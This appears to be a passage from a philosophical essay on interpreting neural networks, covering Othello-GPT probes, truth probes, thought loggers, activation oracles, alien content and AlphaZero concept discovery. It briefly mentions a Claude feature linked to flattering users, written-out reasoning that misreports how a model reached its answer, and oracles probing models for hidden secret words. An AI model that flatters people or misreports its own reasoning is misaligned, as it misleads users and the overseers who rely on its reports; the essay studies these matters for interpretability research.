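A linear probe can read m directly. To identify black discs, it needs weights a, b and c that make am + bp + c positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. The totals for the first and last rows add up to 2c, so c must be positive, but the totals for the middle two rows also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a probe with an extra layer can compute m × p. If about half the squares are empty, a linear probe that classified every empty square correctly and got the colour of discs right half the time would score about 75%, the accuracy Nanda and colleagues found.

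Li and colleagues had concluded that the network's representation of the board wasn't linear, which was true when the discs were labelled black and white but not when they were labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues warned against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that "mine" and "yours" suit the task because a player only needs to know which discs are theirs and which are the opponent's to find a legal move.

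Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's internal board by adding a fixed "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations. Their method averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as the 0.12 for Li and colleagues' method. This similarity isn't surprising, because changing a disc from black to white on black's turn also changes it from "mine" to "yours", so the same moves are legal under either description.

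We have to compare turns to choose between the descriptions. One "mine" direction worked for both players, making a disc black on black's turn and white on white's. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that took information only from one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changed. These findings are good evidence that the network works with "mine" and "yours", even though a suitable probe can also recover the colours.

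The experimenters supplied the colours. If we swapped the colours of the discs and let white go first, the lists of moves would be the same. "Black" could therefore just as well mean "belonging to whoever started".

The squares raise a similar problem. Turning the board through 180 degrees swaps C5 with F4 and D6 with E3, which are the four possible opening moves, and every legal game remains legal. An interpreter who took each symbol to refer to the opposite square could train probes that were just as accurate, and the altered network's moves would also be legal on the turned board. Appealing to Lewis's natural properties can't defeat this version of the permutation argument, because the turned board has the same straight lines and neighbouring squares. To learn that the symbol for C5 refers to C5, the interpreter has to ask the people who prepared the games.

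### Information and use

Chalmers identifies two principles behind methods like these. Probes rely on the information principle, which holds that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in training. The use principle holds that a state represents something if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Interventions test for this by changing the state and seeing what happens.

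Chalmers thinks the information a state carries is a good guide to what it represents in perception, but a weaker one for abstract concepts such as democracy or addition. How the state is used is a better guide for these, but often leaves several possible contents. Many theories therefore combine the two. The Othello studies suggest why, since on black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" correlate with the same activations and lead to the same moves.

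A state can also satisfy both principles without having quite the content its label suggests. Researchers at Anthropic analysed Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activity using a few units from a very large set. Chalmers says their largest had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Texts and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge activated one unit, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. But other bridges could also activate the unit, so its content may be broader than "the Golden Gate Bridge".

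Another unit was active when Claude flattered its user. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the unit might help produce flattering sentences without representing anything as flattery.

He also describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if its belief had changed. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The researchers may have changed what the model associates with the words "Eiffel Tower" more than what it represents about the tower.

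### Probes for truth

The problem of choosing between "black" and "mine" also arises for truth. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested on sentences containing "not" had learned to sort plain statements without finding a general representation of truth.

Friedman and Duede describe later work with more hopeful results. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a clear linear structure for truth in sufficiently large models. A group led by Lennart Bürger found two directions in a model's activations, one that tracks truth in general and another whose relation to truth depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

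If all the training sentences are affirmative, either direction will separate the true ones from the false, just as "black" and "mine" pick out the same discs on black's turn. So a probe might learn the wrong direction, or a mixture of the two. Researchers can correct this by adding negated sentences to the training set.

Researchers can't correct every such mistake so easily. Friedman and Duede suggest that a probe might be tracking what experts widely believe. To distinguish this from truth, researchers need sentences that they know experts are wrong about. Chalmers notes more generally that training a probe requires the right answers. In Othello, a computer can supply them for any position, but an interpreter who wants a model to reveal something new doesn't have them.

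### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers hopes that interpreters will eventually build a thought logger. It would use the computational facts about a system, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, to keep a running list of what the system believes, wants and intends. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the decision to make that move. A complete log might be infinite, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so he suggests recording only active judgments or the most important attitudes.

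Existing methods could supply parts of a log. One group trained separate probes for names and countries, then another probe to find which name and country the model had linked. With these, they could read off a whole proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. But the method finds only the kinds of propositions researchers have prepared for, and it isn't clear how to extend it from beliefs to goals. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer resembles a log, but Chalmers warns that it is often an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

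*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises the objection that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. If so, there is no single log to recover, and a thought logger's output depends on choices the interpreter has already made.

The abstract gives no example, but we can make one from Chalmers's chess program.

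| Log | Goal | Judgment, with credence 0.8 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | I win | Queen to f8 will win | Queen to f8 |
| Losing | I lose | Queen to f8 will lose | Queen to f8 |
| Imitating | I play as an expert would | An expert would play queen to f8 | Queen to f8 |

Under each log, the program has a good reason for its move. Access to the program's internals helps rule out the losing log. If the state labelled "will lose" mostly occurs in positions from which the program goes on to win, the label is wrong by the information principle.

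The imitating log is harder to reject. If the program learned from experts' games, a state that correlates with winning moves will also correlate with the moves experts choose. An engineer could test the program on positions where experts usually make mistakes. If the program finds the winning move, that is evidence against the imitating log. If it makes the same mistake as the experts, a defender of the winning log can still say that the program wanted to win but misjudged the position.

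According to the abstract, we must either reject interpretationism or find stricter constraints. Chalmers could reject it and adopt a causal theory of content, on which the program's training might favour one log. But he grants that nobody has a complete such theory, so for now a thought logger would have to rely on partial ones.

### Looking inside and watching behaviour

Friedman and Duede think internal methods can't answer these questions without much more work on behaviour. A person may have beliefs that guide her at work but not at home, and we discover this by watching her in both places. A probe trained on one kind of prompt could easily miss a similar division in a model. They propose testing models in many circumstances and using internal methods alongside those tests. They argue that perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether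 it has desires.

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, emphasizes the opposite danger, that behaviour alone may mislead us about how a system produces its answers. The horse Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to people's unintended cues and couldn't do arithmetic. Grzankowski argues that we need to know what process produces a system's answers.

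However, the investigators discovered what Hans was doing by testing his behaviour. They put blinders on him, changed the questioner, and found that his performance depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Friedman and Duede recommend tests like these. Grzankowski's advice is more useful when nobody has thought of the right test, because looking inside a system may suggest one.

The Othello studies combine both kinds of evidence. Li and colleagues changed the network's activations, then checked its moves to see whether the change mattered. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This complicates the obvious interpretation that the network first works out where the discs are and then uses this to choose a move. Yet changing the network's representation of the board still changed its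 moves late in the game. They suspect that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board.

### Descriptions in English

A newer method replaces probes with a language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to do this. The researchers take an activation v from the model they are studying and add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the prompt. They adjust v to the size of h, so that the result is

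h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|,

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers. They then ask a question such as "Is this statement true?"

The training set contained about a million examples. The oracle learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words before or after those that produced the activations.

In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations produced by a person's name. It identified facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open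 models answered over 80% of such questions correctly. An oracle is therefore more useful when a model's answers don't reveal what it has learned.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. Even a correct answer may not show much, because an oracle can use the activations to reconstruct the nearby text and then answer from that text, as any reader could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this, and reports that oracles' answers are often too vague to disprove. The secret words are better evidence because they don't appear in the text.

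Even a plain "No" may need interpreting. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some oracles tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for flattery, an oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers compared a random case of flattery with a random case without it, the oracle leaned more towards "Yes" for the flattery about 83% of the time. The oracle's activity contained information missing from its answers, so the researchers again had to infer something like h from an output.

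Bauer and colleagues reduced both vagueness and made-up details by using better training questions and activations from several layers. They also asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but fewer than one case in five still had an answer. Repetition filters out unstable guesses, but it wouldn't reveal that an oracle consistently used a word in an unusual way.

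The oracle's words also depend on the labels its trainers choose. Suppose they trained an oracle for Othello-GPT using answers about black and white discs. It might reliably answer "There is a black disc on E4", since a probe with one extra layer can recover the colours. But this answer wouldn't show that the network works with "mine" and "yours". Because an oracle is usually a copy of the model it describes, it may also share that model's habits. If the model calls ketches "yawls", its copy probably will too, unless its training corrects the mistake.

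In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They reward accurate reconstruction rather than agreement with human answers, yet the descriptions read like plausible interpretations of what is happening inside the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this method with older tools, such as sparse autoencoders, that "don't speak for themselves".

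Accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains a lot of information about the activation, but not that its words have their usual meanings. If the first model swapped "yawl" and "ketch" in its descriptions and the second swapped them back, the reconstructions would be just as good. Since both are language models, they probably start out using the words as most people do. To check that they still do, an interpreter could give the original model text that clearly describes a ketch without naming it, and see which word the first model writes.

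## Go programs and invented words

An activation oracle answers in English, so it can describe a network's states only if English has words for them, and English may not always have them. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call this move a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

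Anyone who can read a Go board can say where AlphaGo played a surprising move, but the reason for the move may have had no name. The surprise doesn't prove that there was an unnamed reason, because a program can also find a strange move by checking more sequences than a person could.

### A cause with no name

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) uses "alien content" for content that people don't have and so can't translate into their own language. In its main example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else. The system picks out a factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite, an undiscovered disease, or a cause that fits none of our categories,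 in which case we wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for.

This is a fairly mild case of ontology mismatch. The system still sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, as a predicate like "is infected" does, and we might learn to do the same from examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system that is free to redesign its own methods. Its maps might contain nothing like a name or a predicate, and might mix distances with political relations until we no longer recognized them as maps.

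Familiar words don't rule out alien content either. Cappelen and Dever raise the possibility that the language model GPT-3, if it means anything, might use English sentences to express constraints on probabilities instead of claims that are true or false. Their own externalism gives some reason to doubt this, since GPT-3 learned its words from people making ordinary claims.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever look for evidence of alien content in a study that used GPT-4 to describe hundreds of thousands of neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". GPT-4 tentatively linked another to truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the descriptions covered much of what the neuron did. Cappelen and Dever warn that this doesn't straightforwardly show alien content. A neuron may help to detect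 several ordinary things that already have names, or GPT-4 may have missed a description that a person could have found.

### Where an alien meaning might come from

A system has an alien metasemantics if its outputs get their content in a different way from human words. Whether the content itself is alien is a separate question. For example, GPT-3 learned partly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the way Common Crawl extracts and stores text might help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". Even so, GPT-3 might mean that snow is white. Conversely, the data-mining system's output might get its content from whatever causes it, as some human words do, and still stand for a factor we have never thought of.

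Someone could abuse this freedom. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock, because of where its quartz crystals are, is saying that it's snowing. They answer Alex by comparing content to a recession. People without money could have a recession if they bartered less, but not merely because they all needed haircuts, since a recession is a slowdown in economic growth. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever gives an output its content must help explain why the output is true in some situations and false in others, and the positions of the crystals don't explain this.

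The reply works only if we know what kind of thing the content is. Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what contents are for when an output has no truth conditions. People use names to pass on information about distant things, which may be why a name's history matters more than the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Cappelen and Dever call such explanations meta-metasemantics, and they are willing to add further levels if a system has too little in common with us at this level.

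In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund doubts that there is an endless series of levels. He suggests that the supposedly higher level may just be a more general theory of how meaning is determined, which covers every possible language and implies the narrower theories. An interpreter can accept this simpler view and still ask what a system's outputs are for.

### Understanding without translation

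We can't translate a system's output if none of our sentences has the same content. Cappelen and Dever propose two alternatives. The first is "bridging", which means finding a content of our own that serves a similar purpose. On one view, someone who says "Ouch" expresses pain without describing it, so no description has the same content. A listener who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will still know to fetch a bandage.

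The second is "integration", or adopting the system's word as our own. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light whenever it finds the factor. We could define "gloobish" as "having the feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever think this is too easy, because someone could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek without learning any Greek.

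They would prefer "gloobish" to mean the factor itself, just as Burge's patient means arthritis by "arthritis" because he defers to doctors. But they aren't sure people can defer to a machine in this way. Deferring may require us to think the machine knows more than we do, and it may not know anything.

Even if this works, a doctor who borrowed "gloobish" could talk about the factor but would have to keep watching the light to find out which patients had it. Putnam was in a similar position with elms, which he could talk about but not recognize.

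### Eklund's stricter standard

Eklund doesn't count the unnamed factor as alien, because a strange predicate, such as "grue", is still a predicate. He reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure from ours. The parts of their sentences might belong to logical categories that our languages lack, or their descriptive statements might have no truth conditions.

It is easy to invent a language that only looks alien. Suppose its speakers form sentences by putting two names side by side, as in "Ruth Anna". If the sentence is true when Ruth and Anna are the same person, we can translate it by adding "is". The philosopher Agustín Rayo gives a more interesting example, a language whose symbols work somewhat like coordinates. The symbols in a sentence together pick out the possible worlds in which it is true, but none of them names an object or stands for a property.

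Eklund asks whether the symbols in such examples represent anything, or whether we have merely matched them with possible worlds. He also asks whether these languages differ deeply from ours. One answer to the second question is that a language is alien only on the surface if its users understand each sentence by turning it into a thought that some object has some property. Eklund isn't sure how far he accepts this answer.

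Eklund also considers the reverse case, in which familiar sentences have an alien structure. Chomsky and his followers hold that people learn language using an inborn capacity specific to it, whereas language models use general learning methods. The sentences models produce might therefore lack the structure of ours. Eklund calls this speculation and sees no reason why a general learner couldn't acquire the usual structure. He thinks we have less reason to expect that structure in a language that AI systems develop for themselves. He believes alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they aren't.

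A language with an alien structure can still share content with ours. A sentence in Rayo's language could be true in exactly the situations in which snow is white. If truth conditions determine content, that sentence has the same content as "Snow is white", even though no part of it refers to snow. Only a language without truth conditions would have no content that our sentences could express.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

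AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Schut and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lack.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones. Let z⁺(t) be the activations at step t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) those at step t of a worse one. They looked for a list of weights v such that

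v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where the dot stands for the weighted sum that a linear probe computes. To find plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the lists that met the condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring minus signs. Unlike with an ordinary probe, nobody decides beforehand what v should detect.

Most of these lists were of no use, so the researchers narrowed them down.

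- They looked only at positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the ideas would be complex ones.
- They trained an earlier version of the network on examples of each idea and tested it on new ones. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- They kept an idea only if they could reconstruct v better from the activations that AlphaZero's games produced than from those that human games produced. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

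Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and tried new ones. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Nobody gave the players a name or description for any idea. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

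| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept because the group was so small. They also acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think this is less likely with experts who already do so routinely. A comparison group of players who studied unrelated positions would have helped to settle this, but the researchers made that comparison only for the networks.

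Two puzzles illustrate one of the ideas the players were learning. In the first, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then brought it back to e3. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is weaker, and White can later sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

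Schut and colleagues describe both plans as a quiet move that improves the position of the pieces and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. They warn that their descriptions may be incomplete, and that it is unclear why the two plans form a single concept for AlphaZero. They add that any description in ordinary language will sound like existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

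This result probably means that human players hadn't named the idea, since they can explain each step in ordinary chess terms. Even that may overstate how new the idea was. The 2023 version suggests that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of pieces, and more to space and activity. Two players can share the concept of space but disagree about how much it matters, so AlphaZero may differ from the grandmasters partly in something like opinion.

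Whichever it was, the players, unlike the doctor who borrowed "gloobish," could now recognize some new cases for themselves, although they had no word for what they were recognizing.

### "Give me a lack answer"

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They put each word in requests such as "How do I get promoted?" followed by "Give me a ___ answer." Then they trained the model on answers with a chosen property, such as being one sentence long. The training changed only the list of numbers that represents each new word.

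They next asked the model what the word meant, although it had never seen a definition. To check its explanation, they replaced the word in the request with the explanation and looked at whether the answers changed in the same way. In this table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

| Property of the answers | Invented word | Model's explanation | Best one-word synonym |
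|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Deliberately wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven properties tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The explanations often worked, but an explanation can have the right effect without giving the right meaning. In Gemma's explanation, the word for deliberately wrong answers referred to incomplete or incoherent ones, "like a digital shrug". A model that follows this description will get a lot wrong, but an incoherent answer is not the same as a confident false one.

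Hewitt and colleagues chose all these properties themselves, so the invented words don't name concepts they discovered inside Gemma. People could already express every one of these properties. One of the more complicated ones was that a stronger Gemini model assigns the answer a higher probability. We can say this in English, but we can't tell whether an answer has the property by reading it. Like the easy definition of "gloobish", the English phrase picks out the property by how a machine responds.

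When asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack" in its suggestions. The researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to questions for the unaltered model, and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a "machine-only synonym", meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models.

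This is at most a familiar word used differently, and perhaps not even that, because a remark can shorten an answer without meaning "short". If someone asks for directions and adds, "My train leaves in five minutes," the reply will probably be brief. Gemma may also have taken "a lack answer" to mean an answer that lacks something, as a person might if given such an odd request. To find out whether "lack" has an unusual meaning for Gemma, an interpreter would have to try the word in other sentences. If Gemma concludes from "The soup lacks salt" that someone should add salt, then "lack" has its ordinary meaning for Gemma as well, and the unusual effect may be limited to "a lack answer", a phrase English speakers don't use.

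### Davidson's argument and the chess results

None of these findings is a clear case of content that humans can't express. This agrees with Davidson's view that we can make sense of a failure to translate only against a background of successful translation. AlphaZero and the grandmasters shared a great deal from the start, including the board, the rules and what counts as winning. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues also found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

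But the chess study could hardly have produced a counterexample. Schut and colleagues wanted ideas they could teach, so they discarded any that didn't help another network learn. If AlphaZero has concepts that no person could grasp, this filter might well have removed them. The grandmasters did worse on two of the ideas, but four puzzles before the teaching and about four after it are too few to show that an idea is beyond human players. The 2023 version describes a failed attempt to learn one idea and suggests that the player may have needed more examples.

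Cappelen and Dever give two replies to the claim that Davidson's method can always produce a translation. The first is that we might see that a system sorts things intelligently and still find that none of our categories match its own. Davidson could accept this for a few categories, as long as we understood enough of the others. The second is that the method works only on something with beliefs and desires, or at least something that acts rationally, and an AI system might have contents without any of these. The second reply is harder for him to accept, because on his view we have no reason to attribute content to a system we can't interpret as having beliefs.

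The chess study gives some reason to doubt a different part of Davidson's argument, his claim that we can recognize an alien scheme only by translating it. The student network got better at new positions after training on examples of an idea, before anyone had tried to put that idea into words. This is evidence that v picks out something useful in chess, and it was obtained without any translation.

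Davidson could fairly point out that AlphaZero has no language, and that we call its new moves better only because we already know the aim of the game. The second point shows that we must share some standard of success with a system to recognize its concepts, but not that we must have a sentence for every distinction it makes.
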